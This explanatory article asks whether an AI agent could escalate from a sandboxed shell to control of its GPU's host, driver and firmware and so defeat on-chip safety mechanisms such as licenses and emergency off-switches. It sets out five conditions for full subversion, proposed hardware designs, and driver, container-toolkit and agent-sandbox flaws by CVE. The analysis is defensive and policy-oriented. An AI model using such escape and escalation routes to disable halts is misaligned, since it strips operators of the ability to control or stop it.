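# Could an AI agent subvert the firmware and drivers of its own accelerator?

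## The layers between a program and the chip, and the five conditions for subverting it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). Data centers run large models on servers that each hold several of these chips. Engineers and policy researchers have built or proposed on-chip safety mechanisms, which are functions inside the chip that report, limit or stop its use for security or governance reasons. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, often including a command line where it can write and run its own programs. Could an agent use those programs to take control of the chip it runs on, and so disable the chip's safety mechanisms?

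A driver is the software an operating system uses to control a device, and part of it runs with the system's highest privileges. Firmware is software that runs on the device's own processors. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes firmware as low-level control software stored in a device's permanent memory, so it survives a loss of power. This is only partly true of an accelerator, because the driver loads some of the chip's firmware from the server's disk each time it starts the chip. Many other parts of a server also run firmware. In the draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, Regenscheid (2017) estimated that a machine has tens or even hundreds of programmable controllers, and listed graphics processors among the highly privileged devices on which the whole machine's security depends.

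Most public knowledge of accelerator internals concerns NVIDIA's chips, and even that is incomplete. NVIDIA leaves the functions of several security processors on its H100 largely undocumented, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct them from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic. The account below of the chip's own processors therefore rests partly on inference.

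### From a shell command to the chip

Suppose an agent runs a short script that multiplies two large tables of numbers on a GPU. NVIDIA (2026) says its OpenShell sandbox can give an agent a GPU through a single launch option, while keeping the agent an unprivileged user with access only to listed files and approved network addresses. A script like this typically starts with few rights, and nobody needs to trust it.

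The script usually runs in a container, an isolated environment on the host, which is the server whose operating system controls the accelerator. The container still shares the host's kernel, the core of that operating system. The kernel and the container runtime, which starts and manages containers, enforce the container's boundary. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a service that hardens containers, notes that the runtime often has high privileges and can make most kinds of request to the kernel, so a flaw in the runtime or the kernel could let a program escape. One of its two examples of workloads that need a stronger boundary is agents that write and execute code without supervision.

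One such boundary is gVisor, an open-source sandbox that handles most of a program's requests itself, in an unprivileged process, so that few reach the real kernel. Its protection is weaker for GPUs, because it copies each supported request and passes it on to the host's driver. The design document, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), lists extra isolation between GPU workloads, beyond what the driver and hardware provide, as a non-goal. gVisor's *TPU Support* describes the same design for TPUs, Google's own accelerators. The sandbox still blocks a large class of attacks on the rest of the kernel, which matters because a program can attack the host without going through the GPU driver.

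Inside the container, the script calls NVIDIA's user libraries, part of a programming platform called CUDA. These libraries run with the script's own rights and enforce no security restrictions, so an agent would gain no privilege by replacing them. To use the chip, the libraries must open special device files and send control requests through them to the kernel driver. The tables of numbers travel separately, through memory that the driver has made accessible to the program. According to the gVisor document, the driver labels every object it creates with a numeric handle and by default stops one application from using another's objects.

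The kernel driver is the first layer that requires substantial trust. It runs inside the host's kernel, so the host has no defense against it, and it also controls what each program may do on the GPU. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of GPU security, the driver allocates the page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical locations in the GPU's memory, and a unit on the chip called the GPU memory management unit enforces those maps. The study defines a party as privileged on the GPU if it can do what the kernel driver can do, such as read and write any of the GPU's memory or issue control commands. A flaw in the driver can therefore affect the security of both the host and the GPU. Outsiders can read the driver code for NVIDIA's newest GPUs, because NVIDIA supports generations from Blackwell onward only through the open version of its kernel modules.

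In cloud data centers, the operating system often runs on top of a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual machines on one server and keeps them apart with help from the processor's hardware. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel, so a program that breaks out of its container is still inside the guest. But cloud operators commonly assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the kernel driver then runs inside the guest. In Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, the guide to an experimental feature of its agent sandboxes, the user supplies the guest with NVIDIA's kernel modules, libraries and firmware. The hypervisor still protects the server and its other customers, but the guest's kernel has direct access to the GPU, so whoever controls that kernel has the driver's powers over the chip.

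The GPU now uses direct memory access to fetch the two tables, reading them from the server's memory without involving the central processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page treats this access as by far the most critical part of a device's interface to secure, because a device that can read and write system memory without restriction can undo every protection above it. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. The kernel or hypervisor sets the limits, and the hardware enforces them. On some machines the IOMMU can't isolate each device, because neighboring devices can exchange data without passing through it. The kernel must then treat those devices as one group and assign them together. The IOMMU protects the host from a misbehaving accelerator, but it doesn't protect the accelerator from the host.

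The driver sends its requests to firmware on the chip. NVIDIA's recent GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), that starts the chip and manages its resources. The *GSP Firmware* chapter of NVIDIA's driver manual states that GPUs with this processor use it by default, and that it performs tasks the driver traditionally performed on the host. In effect, the driver is now split between the server and the chip, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that pass between the two parts.

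The half on the chip is harder to change than the half on the host. Its firmware comes bundled with the host's driver, which delivers it at startup, but NVIDIA signs the files cryptographically and processors on the chip check the signatures before running anything. Unless that check has a flaw, a corrupted driver can send commands to the firmware or prevent it from starting, but can't substitute its own firmware. The driver still has wide access in the chip's normal mode, where, as Gu and colleagues note, administrators of the host can freely read and modify the GPU's memory and the control registers that hold its settings. A confidential-computing mode, made for customers who do not trust the host, removes most of that access.

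The multiplication happens in the GPU's cores and in its memory, which is usually GDDR in workstation cards and HBM, a faster stacked type, in data-center chips. The numbers are unencrypted while the chip works on them. At this layer, the memory management unit keeps one program's data from another, using maps that the driver wrote. This protection depends on the memory keeping what the driver stored, so faults that flip stored bits can break it. The result then travels back up through the same layers to the script, and the agent reads a few lines of text.

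### Two components outside the operating system

The code that checks a firmware signature must itself be trusted, and that trust starts at the root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that checks all later firmware and that nothing else checks. According to NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust*, such components must therefore be secure by design. Gu and colleagues trace the H100's chain of checks, which starts with a separate security chip on boards that have one. That chip and permanent code inside the GPU both verify the firmware of the GPU's first security processor, which then verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor. Each GPU also holds a unique key, burned in at manufacture, that it can use to produce attestation, a signed report of the firmware and settings it is running. Designers of roots of trust plan for a hostile host and for stronger attacks. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*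 specification, an open design for a root of trust in data-center processors and GPUs, aims to protect its most valuable secrets even from an attacker who already controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own, though a given product may miss that target.

The management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server's board that can update and restart the server. It runs independently of the operating system and, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes, keeps working when the server is shut down. Administrators need it to repair thousands of servers remotely. NSA (2023), in a joint warning with CISA, said an intruder could use the BMC to switch off the checks that protect a server's startup, manipulate data on attached storage, and spread implants, which are malicious code hidden in firmware to survive a restart or a reinstalled operating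 system.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* supports the warning with 18 flaws that the company's own security team found in a widely deployed controller firmware, ranging from poor handling of credentials to memory corruption. An attacker needed to reach the controller's management interface, in some cases with a valid login and in at least one without. The flaws threatened both the controller's login and its separation from the host, and in tests the team took control of the controller and then of the host's operating system. NVIDIA reported the flaws to American Megatrends, the firmware's vendor, so that it could patch them and coordinate fixes with its customers, and also published its own vulnerability notices. The controller gives an attacker a second route to the accelerator because it can reach the GPU's configuration without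 going through the host's driver. Firmware delivered by this route still has to pass the chip's signature checks.

### The argument to test

An agent fully subverts its own accelerator only if all five of the following conditions hold.

1. The agent's code reaches a machine attached to the accelerator that runs the agent.
2. The code gains control of that host.
3. That control extends into the accelerator's firmware.
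4. The safety mechanism depends on what the code has reached.
5. The change lasts and goes unnoticed.

The first condition is that the agent's commands run on a machine hosting the accelerator that runs its model. The model's arithmetic happens on one set of servers, but its commands may run elsewhere, such as on a rented virtual machine with no accelerator or a developer's laptop. Taking over such a machine completely would not help the agent subvert the chip that computes its next word. Even if the sandbox has a GPU, it may not be the one running the model.

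The second condition is privilege escalation, which means going from the limited rights of a program in a container to the rights of the kernel. If a hypervisor has assigned the GPU to a virtual machine, controlling the guest's kernel is enough to meet this condition for the chip, even though the agent still can't control the host server.

The third condition, as used here, requires hostile code to change what the firmware does or make it act against its own rules. Being able to send the firmware any command that a driver may send is not enough, because that already follows from the second condition. A mechanism that any driver could turn off with a routine command would offer no protection against a hostile host in the first place.

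Whether the fourth condition holds depends on where designers put the mechanism. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page, a vulnerability in an underlying component can compromise every security mechanism that relies on it. But if a usage limit sits in fixed circuitry, or in a security processor that the compromised firmware cannot command, controlling that firmware does not remove the limit.

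The fifth condition is the most open to dispute. It is included partly because the GPU System Processor receives its firmware again each time the driver starts it, so a change confined to the running copy should disappear at the next reset, and attestation gives an operator a chance to notice changes that remain. But how much duration matters depends on the mechanism. If the mechanism meters or licenses a chip's use over months, an hour's lapse that the operator notices and repairs does little harm. An hour may be all an attacker needs, however, if the mechanism is meant to halt a chip in an emergency, and a critic could reasonably drop the condition for that case.

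Full subversion requires all five conditions, so it fails if any one of them does. Its probability is the probability of the first condition, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. As an illustration, if every factor were one half, the product would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, but nobody has measured the actual factors. Multiplying five separately estimated base rates will probably give too low a figure, because the conditions are not independent. An agent skilled enough to take over a host is also more likely than most to find a flaw in firmware. The product also covers only a single attempt. Companies run very large numbers of agents on nearly identical machines, so a flaw that an agent exploits once may be exploitable in many places until somebody fixes it.

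News of a serious GPU flaw usually concerns something less than full subversion. The mildest outcome is a crash. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who controls the host can deny service at will, and that confidential computing does not try to prevent this. An agent that crashed its own accelerator would also stop itself. Regenscheid separates attacks that leave a machine inoperable, perhaps permanently, from those that plant lasting malicious code in its firmware, and only the second kind resembles what the five conditions describe. Corrupted results are more serious than a crash. Altered data in GPU memory can make a model's answers wrong without giving anyone control over the chip.

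Access to another user's data is more serious, because the memory of a shared accelerator may hold other customers' prompts or the weights of a valuable model. Google Cloud tells customers not to let sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU, saying the chip does not fully isolate them from each other. Such a leak can happen on a machine unrelated to the agent's own model, without any change to firmware.

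Control of the host alone is the worst of the lesser outcomes. It meets the second condition but none of the later ones. An intruder could read whatever the driver can read, alter programs on their way to the chip, and switch the server off, but the accelerator would still run the firmware its maker signed.

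## On-chip safety mechanisms and the attacker they were designed against

An intruder who controls the host but not the chip's firmware can still defeat a safety mechanism that depends on the host. The fourth condition therefore depends on how engineers build these mechanisms, most of which don't exist yet. Their designers mainly wanted to prevent smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but exporters and officials have no reliable way to find out who holds a chip after it ships, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper recounts the case of a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, first used them in a data center in Malaysia, where inspectors would expect to see them, and then moved them to China.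 Chips whose location could be verified, or that stopped working without permission, would make such schemes harder.

The term "on-chip" is loose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes mechanisms in network cards and switches, and some that need only a change to firmware or drivers. Where a mechanism runs matters a lot here, because one in the driver fails as soon as an attacker controls the host's kernel, even if the firmware is untouched.

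### Reports, locations, licenses and links

With usage reporting, a chip produces signed measurements of its own use, such as how much computation it performed or how many hours it ran. An auditor could then check a developer's claims without seeing the model or its data. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) would base such reports on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The mechanism relies on both the counting code and the signing key. If hostile code controlled the counter, the chip would sign a false number with a genuine key, so a useful report also has to cover the firmware that produced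 it.

Location verification usually works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The method relies on a secret key inside the chip, because the server uses the signature to tell which machine replied.

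Researchers disagree about how much location verification would achieve. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that software alone could probably verify a chip's location, fairly cheaply and soon. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, partly because a chip's location reveals little about its use. A GPU in Singapore, for example, might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That objection is mostly about what officials could infer from a location, and it doesn't undermine the timing method. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favors pings, with physical inspections to follow up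 leads, and judges the cost feasible but not trivial. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

An expiring license goes further, because it can stop the chip. The chip meters its own operations against a license from the manufacturer or a regulator, and slows down or shuts off when the license is used up. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* sketches an architecture in which a hardened security module enforces the license and also blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date. Owners would then have to install security patches, which would close known firmware flaws much faster than voluntary updates do. These controls depend on the meter, the module's check of the license's signature, and the module's ability to halt the rest of the chip.

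Limits on linking chips together make them a poor choice for training frontier models, because developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data at high speed. A chip that can exchange data at full speed with only a limited number of others is still useful for smaller jobs. Under the proposal in CNAS's working paper, the exporter could adjust the limit as training methods change. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections so that each component can verify what it is connected to. The limit holds only as long as an attacker can't change the stored settings or get the keys.

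### Building an off-switch in firmware or in circuits

Most off-switch designs make the chip stop by default unless it regularly receives permission to continue. This permission is in effect an expiring license that its issuer is prepared to withhold. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that the chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

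The quickest way to build an operating license is in firmware. Petrie and colleagues had earlier proposed a version that uses the security hardware already in AI chips, and CNAS thought in 2024 that firmware updates could add an early form of the license to exported chips in the short term. CNAS estimated that the work on adequately secure hardware would take 18 months to four years. The drawback of the firmware version is that a single check in one place decides whether the whole chip runs. Petrie worries about sophisticated physical attacks on that check, but a software flaw in the firmware that performs it would be just as useful to an attacker.

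Petrie's newer design moves the check from firmware into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread through the chip. Each block performs a minor but essential operation, such as part of an addition or the routing of data packets, and has an allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number, so old licenses can't be reused. The block then checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. A valid license adds to the allowance, each operation subtracts one, and at zero the block stops performing its operation. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million, or half a percent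 of the 80 billion in an H100.

The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, rather than just one, without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Controlling the firmware wouldn't be enough, because the design treats everything outside a block as untrusted, including the ordinary on-chip controller that would carry requests and licenses back and forth. Hostile firmware could drop the messages, in which case the chip would soon stop, but it could not forge a license, and restarting the chip would only reset the allowance to zero. An attacker could therefore meet the third condition in full and still fail at the fourth, if the manufacturer built the blocks correctly.

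Thousands of copies help against an attack that must succeed separately on each block, as a physical one must, but much less against a design mistake, which every copy would contain. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one chip, with different cryptography and in some cases none. The signing keys are another weakness, because a thief who stole them could license any chip, and Petrie suggests splitting them among several parties. Petrie also recommends licenses that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work, but a chip with such a license would keep running for days after the authorizer decided to halt it.

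*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism with a wider purpose, called flexHEG. A separate guarantee processor monitors what an accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules, and an enclosure protects both from tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits directly on the paths by which data enters and leaves the accelerator, so it can block traffic without the cooperation of the accelerator's own firmware. A weaker version would consist of firmware changes alone. The rules could cover the size of a training run or the conditions under which a developer may deploy a model, and the parties could update them later. This flexibility weakens security, because the guarantee processor runs changeable software, whereas a security block performs one fixed check and can't be reprogrammed. The designers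 want the software to be open so that outsiders can look for flaws in it.

### What ships, and what Congress may require

Of these mechanisms, data centers use only reporting and location checks on AI chips at any scale, and mostly in software. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service that uses a small open-source program on the host. The program sends data such as power use, temperature and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service, and changes nothing on the machine. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it also collects signed measurements from the GPU itself, which NVIDIA compares with the values it expects, daily or on demand. The service supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without this attestation. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service judges location from server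 data and communication delays. Because the monitoring program runs on the host, its ordinary readings are only as trustworthy as the host, whereas the signed measurements originate on the chip.

The service was originally optional for operators. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about the number O'Gara and colleagues give for a single frontier training cluster. NVIDIA describes the service as read-only, so it can report a chip in the wrong place but can't stop the chip from running.

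Some existing products resemble the other mechanisms. CNAS's working paper notes that some chip firms sell operating licenses that let them remotely deactivate certain features. NVIDIA's A800, a 2022 product for the Chinese market, had slower links to other chips than the A100 it replaced, but the slower speed was a fixed specification, not an adjustable limit. Expiring licenses for a whole AI chip, adjustable limits on linking, off-switches, security blocks and guarantee processors all remain proposals.

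US law may soon require security mechanisms for advanced chips, but probably not an off-switch. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and it defines a mechanism so broadly that periodic on-site audits would count. Such audits involve no on-chip software for an agent to subvert, but Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected.

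By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to fold three export measures into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the MATCH Act would restrict the equipment that makes advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips shipped abroad (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the lawmakers needed. Politico described it as his first public sign of support (relayed in Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). As of December 4, congressional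 leaders had not yet released the final text of the package.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview from MIT Technology Review, reports that NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. A little over two weeks later, NVIDIA decided to require location checks of some customers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

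### The argument over kill switches

NVIDIA has been much firmer about mechanisms that can stop a chip. In August 2025, after some commentators and policymakers suggested building kill switches into exported chips, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports its main argument, that such a feature would give hackers a way into the chip and introduce other vulnerabilities. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* notes that NVIDIA repeated the assurance when it launched its monitoring service.

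Supporters of on-chip mechanisms reply that NVIDIA has conflated several things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says location checks would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would reveal less than the operating data NVIDIA already collects from customers. CNAS concedes that the government's record is bad. The Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency designed to protect communications, contained a back door that gave officials access to private data. As a counterexample, CNAS points to the security module in Apple's phones, which refuses unauthorized firmware and which customers value because it deters theft.

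These replies answer the objection about secrecy well, since a published licensing scheme that the buyer agrees to is not a secret backdoor, and a location check can't switch anything off. They don't answer NVIDIA's other objection, that any mechanism that can halt a chip gives somebody a new way to halt it wrongly. Petrie accepts this, and lists preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work among the design's security goals. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, every chip that depended on them would eventually shut down permanently. An agent that found a flaw in an off-switch might be able to stop other people's chips more easily than it could keep its own running.

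Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, gives other reasons for caution in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024). New features don't protect chips already sold, so it would take years for protected chips to make up most of those in use. Attackers have repeatedly broken hardware that its makers considered secure. A mechanism also controls some technical property, such as the speed of the links between chips, and developers may find ways to train models that no longer depend on it. Heim wants policymakers to ask first whether a simpler tool, such as obligations on cloud providers, could do the same job. O'Gara and colleagues also expect long lead times, but conclude that research must begin early so that governments have the option later. The two positions are compatible, but Heim's is the better guide to what protects a data center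 in 2026.

NVIDIA is the one real case of a manufacturer that shipped a limit on how its product could be used and had to defend it. In early 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its graphics cards, the company released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Ethereum was then the most popular currency to mine on GPUs. NVIDIA said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware verified one another, so that nobody could simply remove the limiter.

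The limiter failed in two ways. First, in March 2021 NVIDIA mistakenly published a development version of its driver that lacked the restriction for some uses. Anyone who owned the card could install it, with no special access, and get back much or all of the missing speed. NVIDIA withdrew the driver and later sold revised cards that would not work with it. Second, the limiter had to recognize mining from the way a program used the card, and over the following year developers of mining software found ways to do the same work without triggering the full slowdown. They needed only an owner's ordinary control of the computer. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was advertising full speed on most of the restricted cards. NVIDIA adjusted the limiter along the way, but the contest ended only when Ethereum switched, in September 2022, to a system that doesn't use mining.

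Neither incident required anyone to replace the firmware NVIDIA had signed. The boundary between the manufacturer's policy and the owner's software failed without the third condition coming into play. The case is a poor guide to some of the newer proposals, because a license check doesn't need to infer what a program is doing. It applies better to mechanisms that do, including rules that distinguish a large training run from other work. It also shows how quickly a software bypass spreads, since every owner of an affected card could download it once one developer had found it.

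### An attacker without hands

In most of the proposals, the attacker owns the chips, as the miners owned their cards. CNAS distinguishes three contexts. In a minimally adversarial one, users have little reason to cheat, or too much to lose. In a covertly adversarial one, they would cheat if they could hide it, so it may be enough to make tampering leave permanent marks and to carry out occasional inspections. In an openly adversarial one, they don't care whether anyone notices, so the chip has to resist attack on its own. Petrie plans mainly for a secret project with a billion dollars and expert staff, and at the extreme for a state that possesses the chips. Loss of control over AI is one of the dangers that motivate Petrie's paper, but the attackers it describes are people.

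An AI agent can't cut into a chip, probe it for secrets or fire a laser at a circuit unless it persuades someone to do so. This removes much of what makes the openly adversarial context so hard. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. They may still be good enough against an attacker who has only software. Software can cause some physical faults, of which Rowhammer is the best-known example, but enclosures, shielding and circuits that detect tampering are mostly meant to stop attackers with physical access.

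A chip's owner also starts with full control of the host, while an agent normally has to gain it. The designers assumed a stronger attacker than an agent in this respect, so a mechanism that holds against a hostile owner should hold against an agent that has taken over the owner's server.

Deterrence is less reliable against an AI agent than against a company. In the covertly adversarial context, it works because a company fears fines, prosecution or the loss of its chip supply. An agent has no export license to lose, and although it might avoid detection because its operator would shut it down, nobody can assume that it will weigh that risk as a company would. A software change also leaves no marks on the casing for an inspector to find, so detecting an agent's tampering has to rely on attestation instead of the seals and inspections used against people.

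The biggest difference is that the agent's operator is normally on the defenders' side. In the smuggling case, the person who runs the server is the adversary, so the mechanism must work without any help on site. An operator who distrusts an agent can watch the network, reinstall the host or cut the power, and none of these depends on the chip. But the operator's cooperation also makes licensing less effective against an agent. An agent running on a lawfully purchased chip in an approved location already passes every location check, and the operator's systems routinely renew the chip's license. The agent would not need to break the mechanism until somebody decided to withhold the next license.

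An agent can't physically handle chips, but it can work fast and run as many copies. Physical attacks scale poorly because each chip takes hours in a laboratory, so Petrie's security goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. A software flaw can be exploited without that work on each chip. Hardware can still reduce the advantage of speed by limiting how often an attacker can try. One of Petrie's alternative blocks uses no cryptography and holds 10,000 secret bits, 50 of which a license must reproduce correctly. After five years of monthly licenses and some spares, about 100 in all, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 of the bits and would still have to guess around 25 of the 50 in each new request. That takes about 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, attempts. If the block makes each attempt last a second, the guessing takes about a year, however fast the attacker is. Many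 copies working on many chips could expect an early success somewhere, but it would unlock only one block on one chip.

An agent also has reason to disable only some of these mechanisms. Location checks would matter to it only if it were trying to run on stolen chips. Usage reports, limits on linking chips together and, above all, an emergency halt could get in its way. How well each mechanism would resist attack depends on where its maker puts the decisive check. A check in a security block would still work if the firmware were compromised, and one in signed firmware would still work if the host were compromised, so long as the firmware had no exploitable flaw. Control of the host's kernel would be enough to defeat a check in the driver or in a monitoring program on the host.

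## Flaws in GPU drivers and container software

On a server with GPUs, the GPU driver is one of the most promising places for an attacker to look for a mistake that would give them control of the host's kernel. The driver runs with the kernel's privileges and is very large, with well over a thousand types of command passing between its two halves alone. It also has to accept complicated requests from untrusted programs. A program that uses a GPU asks the driver directly to reserve memory, share it, queue work and release everything at the end, whereas a program that saves a file goes through the kernel's file system and doesn't deal with the disk's driver.

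Such requests contain sizes, handles and list positions, and the driver has to check each one before acting on it. NVIDIA's driver for Windows and Linux did not properly validate a list position supplied by a calling program, a flaw listed as CVE-2025-23278 in a public database of software flaws (GCVE, 2025). An attacker who could call the driver might therefore alter data or crash the system. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in its July 2025 driver update.

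Timing mistakes are harder to find. The driver allocates memory to many programs at once and later frees it. If it keeps using memory after freeing it, an attacker may by then control the contents. This flaw is called a use-after-free. CVE-2026-24187 is one example, and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes it as the most severe of 14 flaws that NVIDIA fixed in May 2026. The UAE Cyber Security Council rated it 8.8 out of 10 and warned that an attacker might use it to run code and gain privileges through the Linux driver. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists driver releases in the 595 series before 595.71.05 as vulnerable.

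Security researchers class this flaw as "local", meaning that the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. The label understates the risk on a server that runs AI agents, because an agent with a command line and a GPU already has the access that a remote intruder would first have to gain. Secualive's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026) gives the ratings for another flaw from May, a missing permission check in the driver's kernel layer that gave users improper access to GPU resources. The attack required local access and low privileges, was not complex, and needed no action from another person. The possible damage to secrecy, integrity and availability was rated high.

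In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, an operator that managed GPU servers for a financial company asked whether it still had to install a fix for a local flaw, given that the servers were on a network with no outside connection. The question is reasonable if only trusted staff run known programs on those servers. If agents wrote and ran their own code there, the operator would clearly need the fix, because isolating the network does not stop an attacker who is already on the machine. OSG, a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, has a similar problem with human users, who bring their own programs to shared machines. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) treated the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant part of NVIDIA's May announcements.

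The scores also depend on whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component to something that component was not supposed to control. Under version 3.1 of the standard scoring formula, a flaw with the same ratings as CVE-2026-24190 gets 8.8 if the damage can spread this way and 7.8 if it can't. A score measures how easy and how harmful an attack would be, not how likely anyone is to try it. It also assumes that the attacker can reach the flawed component, but an agent whose sandbox has no GPU normally can't send the driver anything.

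### Which boundary a flaw crosses

News reports often use "GPU flaw" for four different things, partly because NVIDIA announces several of them in the same bulletins.

| Where the flaw is | What the attacker needs first | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | To run a program that can use the GPU | From the program to the kernel that runs the driver |
| Container toolkit | To influence how a container starts | From the container to the host |
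| Virtual-GPU software | To control a virtual machine that shares a GPU | From the guest to the hypervisor |
| Firmware | Usually, to control the driver | From the host to the chip's own processors |

An attacker who exploits a driver flaw gains control of the host if containers run directly on it, but only of the guest's kernel if a hypervisor has assigned the whole GPU to one virtual machine.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is software that makes GPUs available inside containers. While the container runtime sets up a container, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks, which supply the device files and libraries the container needs. The hooks run outside the container, with more privileges than it will have. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in some of these hooks and rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. The flaw is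 an "untrusted search path", meaning that a program looks for code in a place an attacker can influence. An attacker who could get their own container started on the machine might run code with elevated permissions, and so escape the container, read or alter data, or stop the service. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in toolkit version 1.17.8.

Updating the driver would not have fixed that flaw, because it did not depend on a mistake in the driver. The flaw was also of limited use to an agent already confined in a running container, since the hooks run while a container starts. The agent would have needed a way to get new containers built and started. Many coding agents have one, because people routinely ask them to package software in containers.

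Sandboxes made specially for agents have had serious flaws too. On August 25, 2026, NVIDIA released fixes for 18 flaws in its OpenShell sandbox and the related product NemoClaw. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9. CVE-2026-65093 allowed code to escape from the sandbox, and CVE-2026-65083 was a failure to properly restrict input in the interface that sets sandboxes up. Either might have let an attacker run code and gain privileges outside the sandbox. A third, lower-rated flaw weakened the rules on which network addresses a sandboxed program may contact. All of them relate to the second condition, and an attacker could have escaped the sandbox without any weakness in the GPU or its driver.

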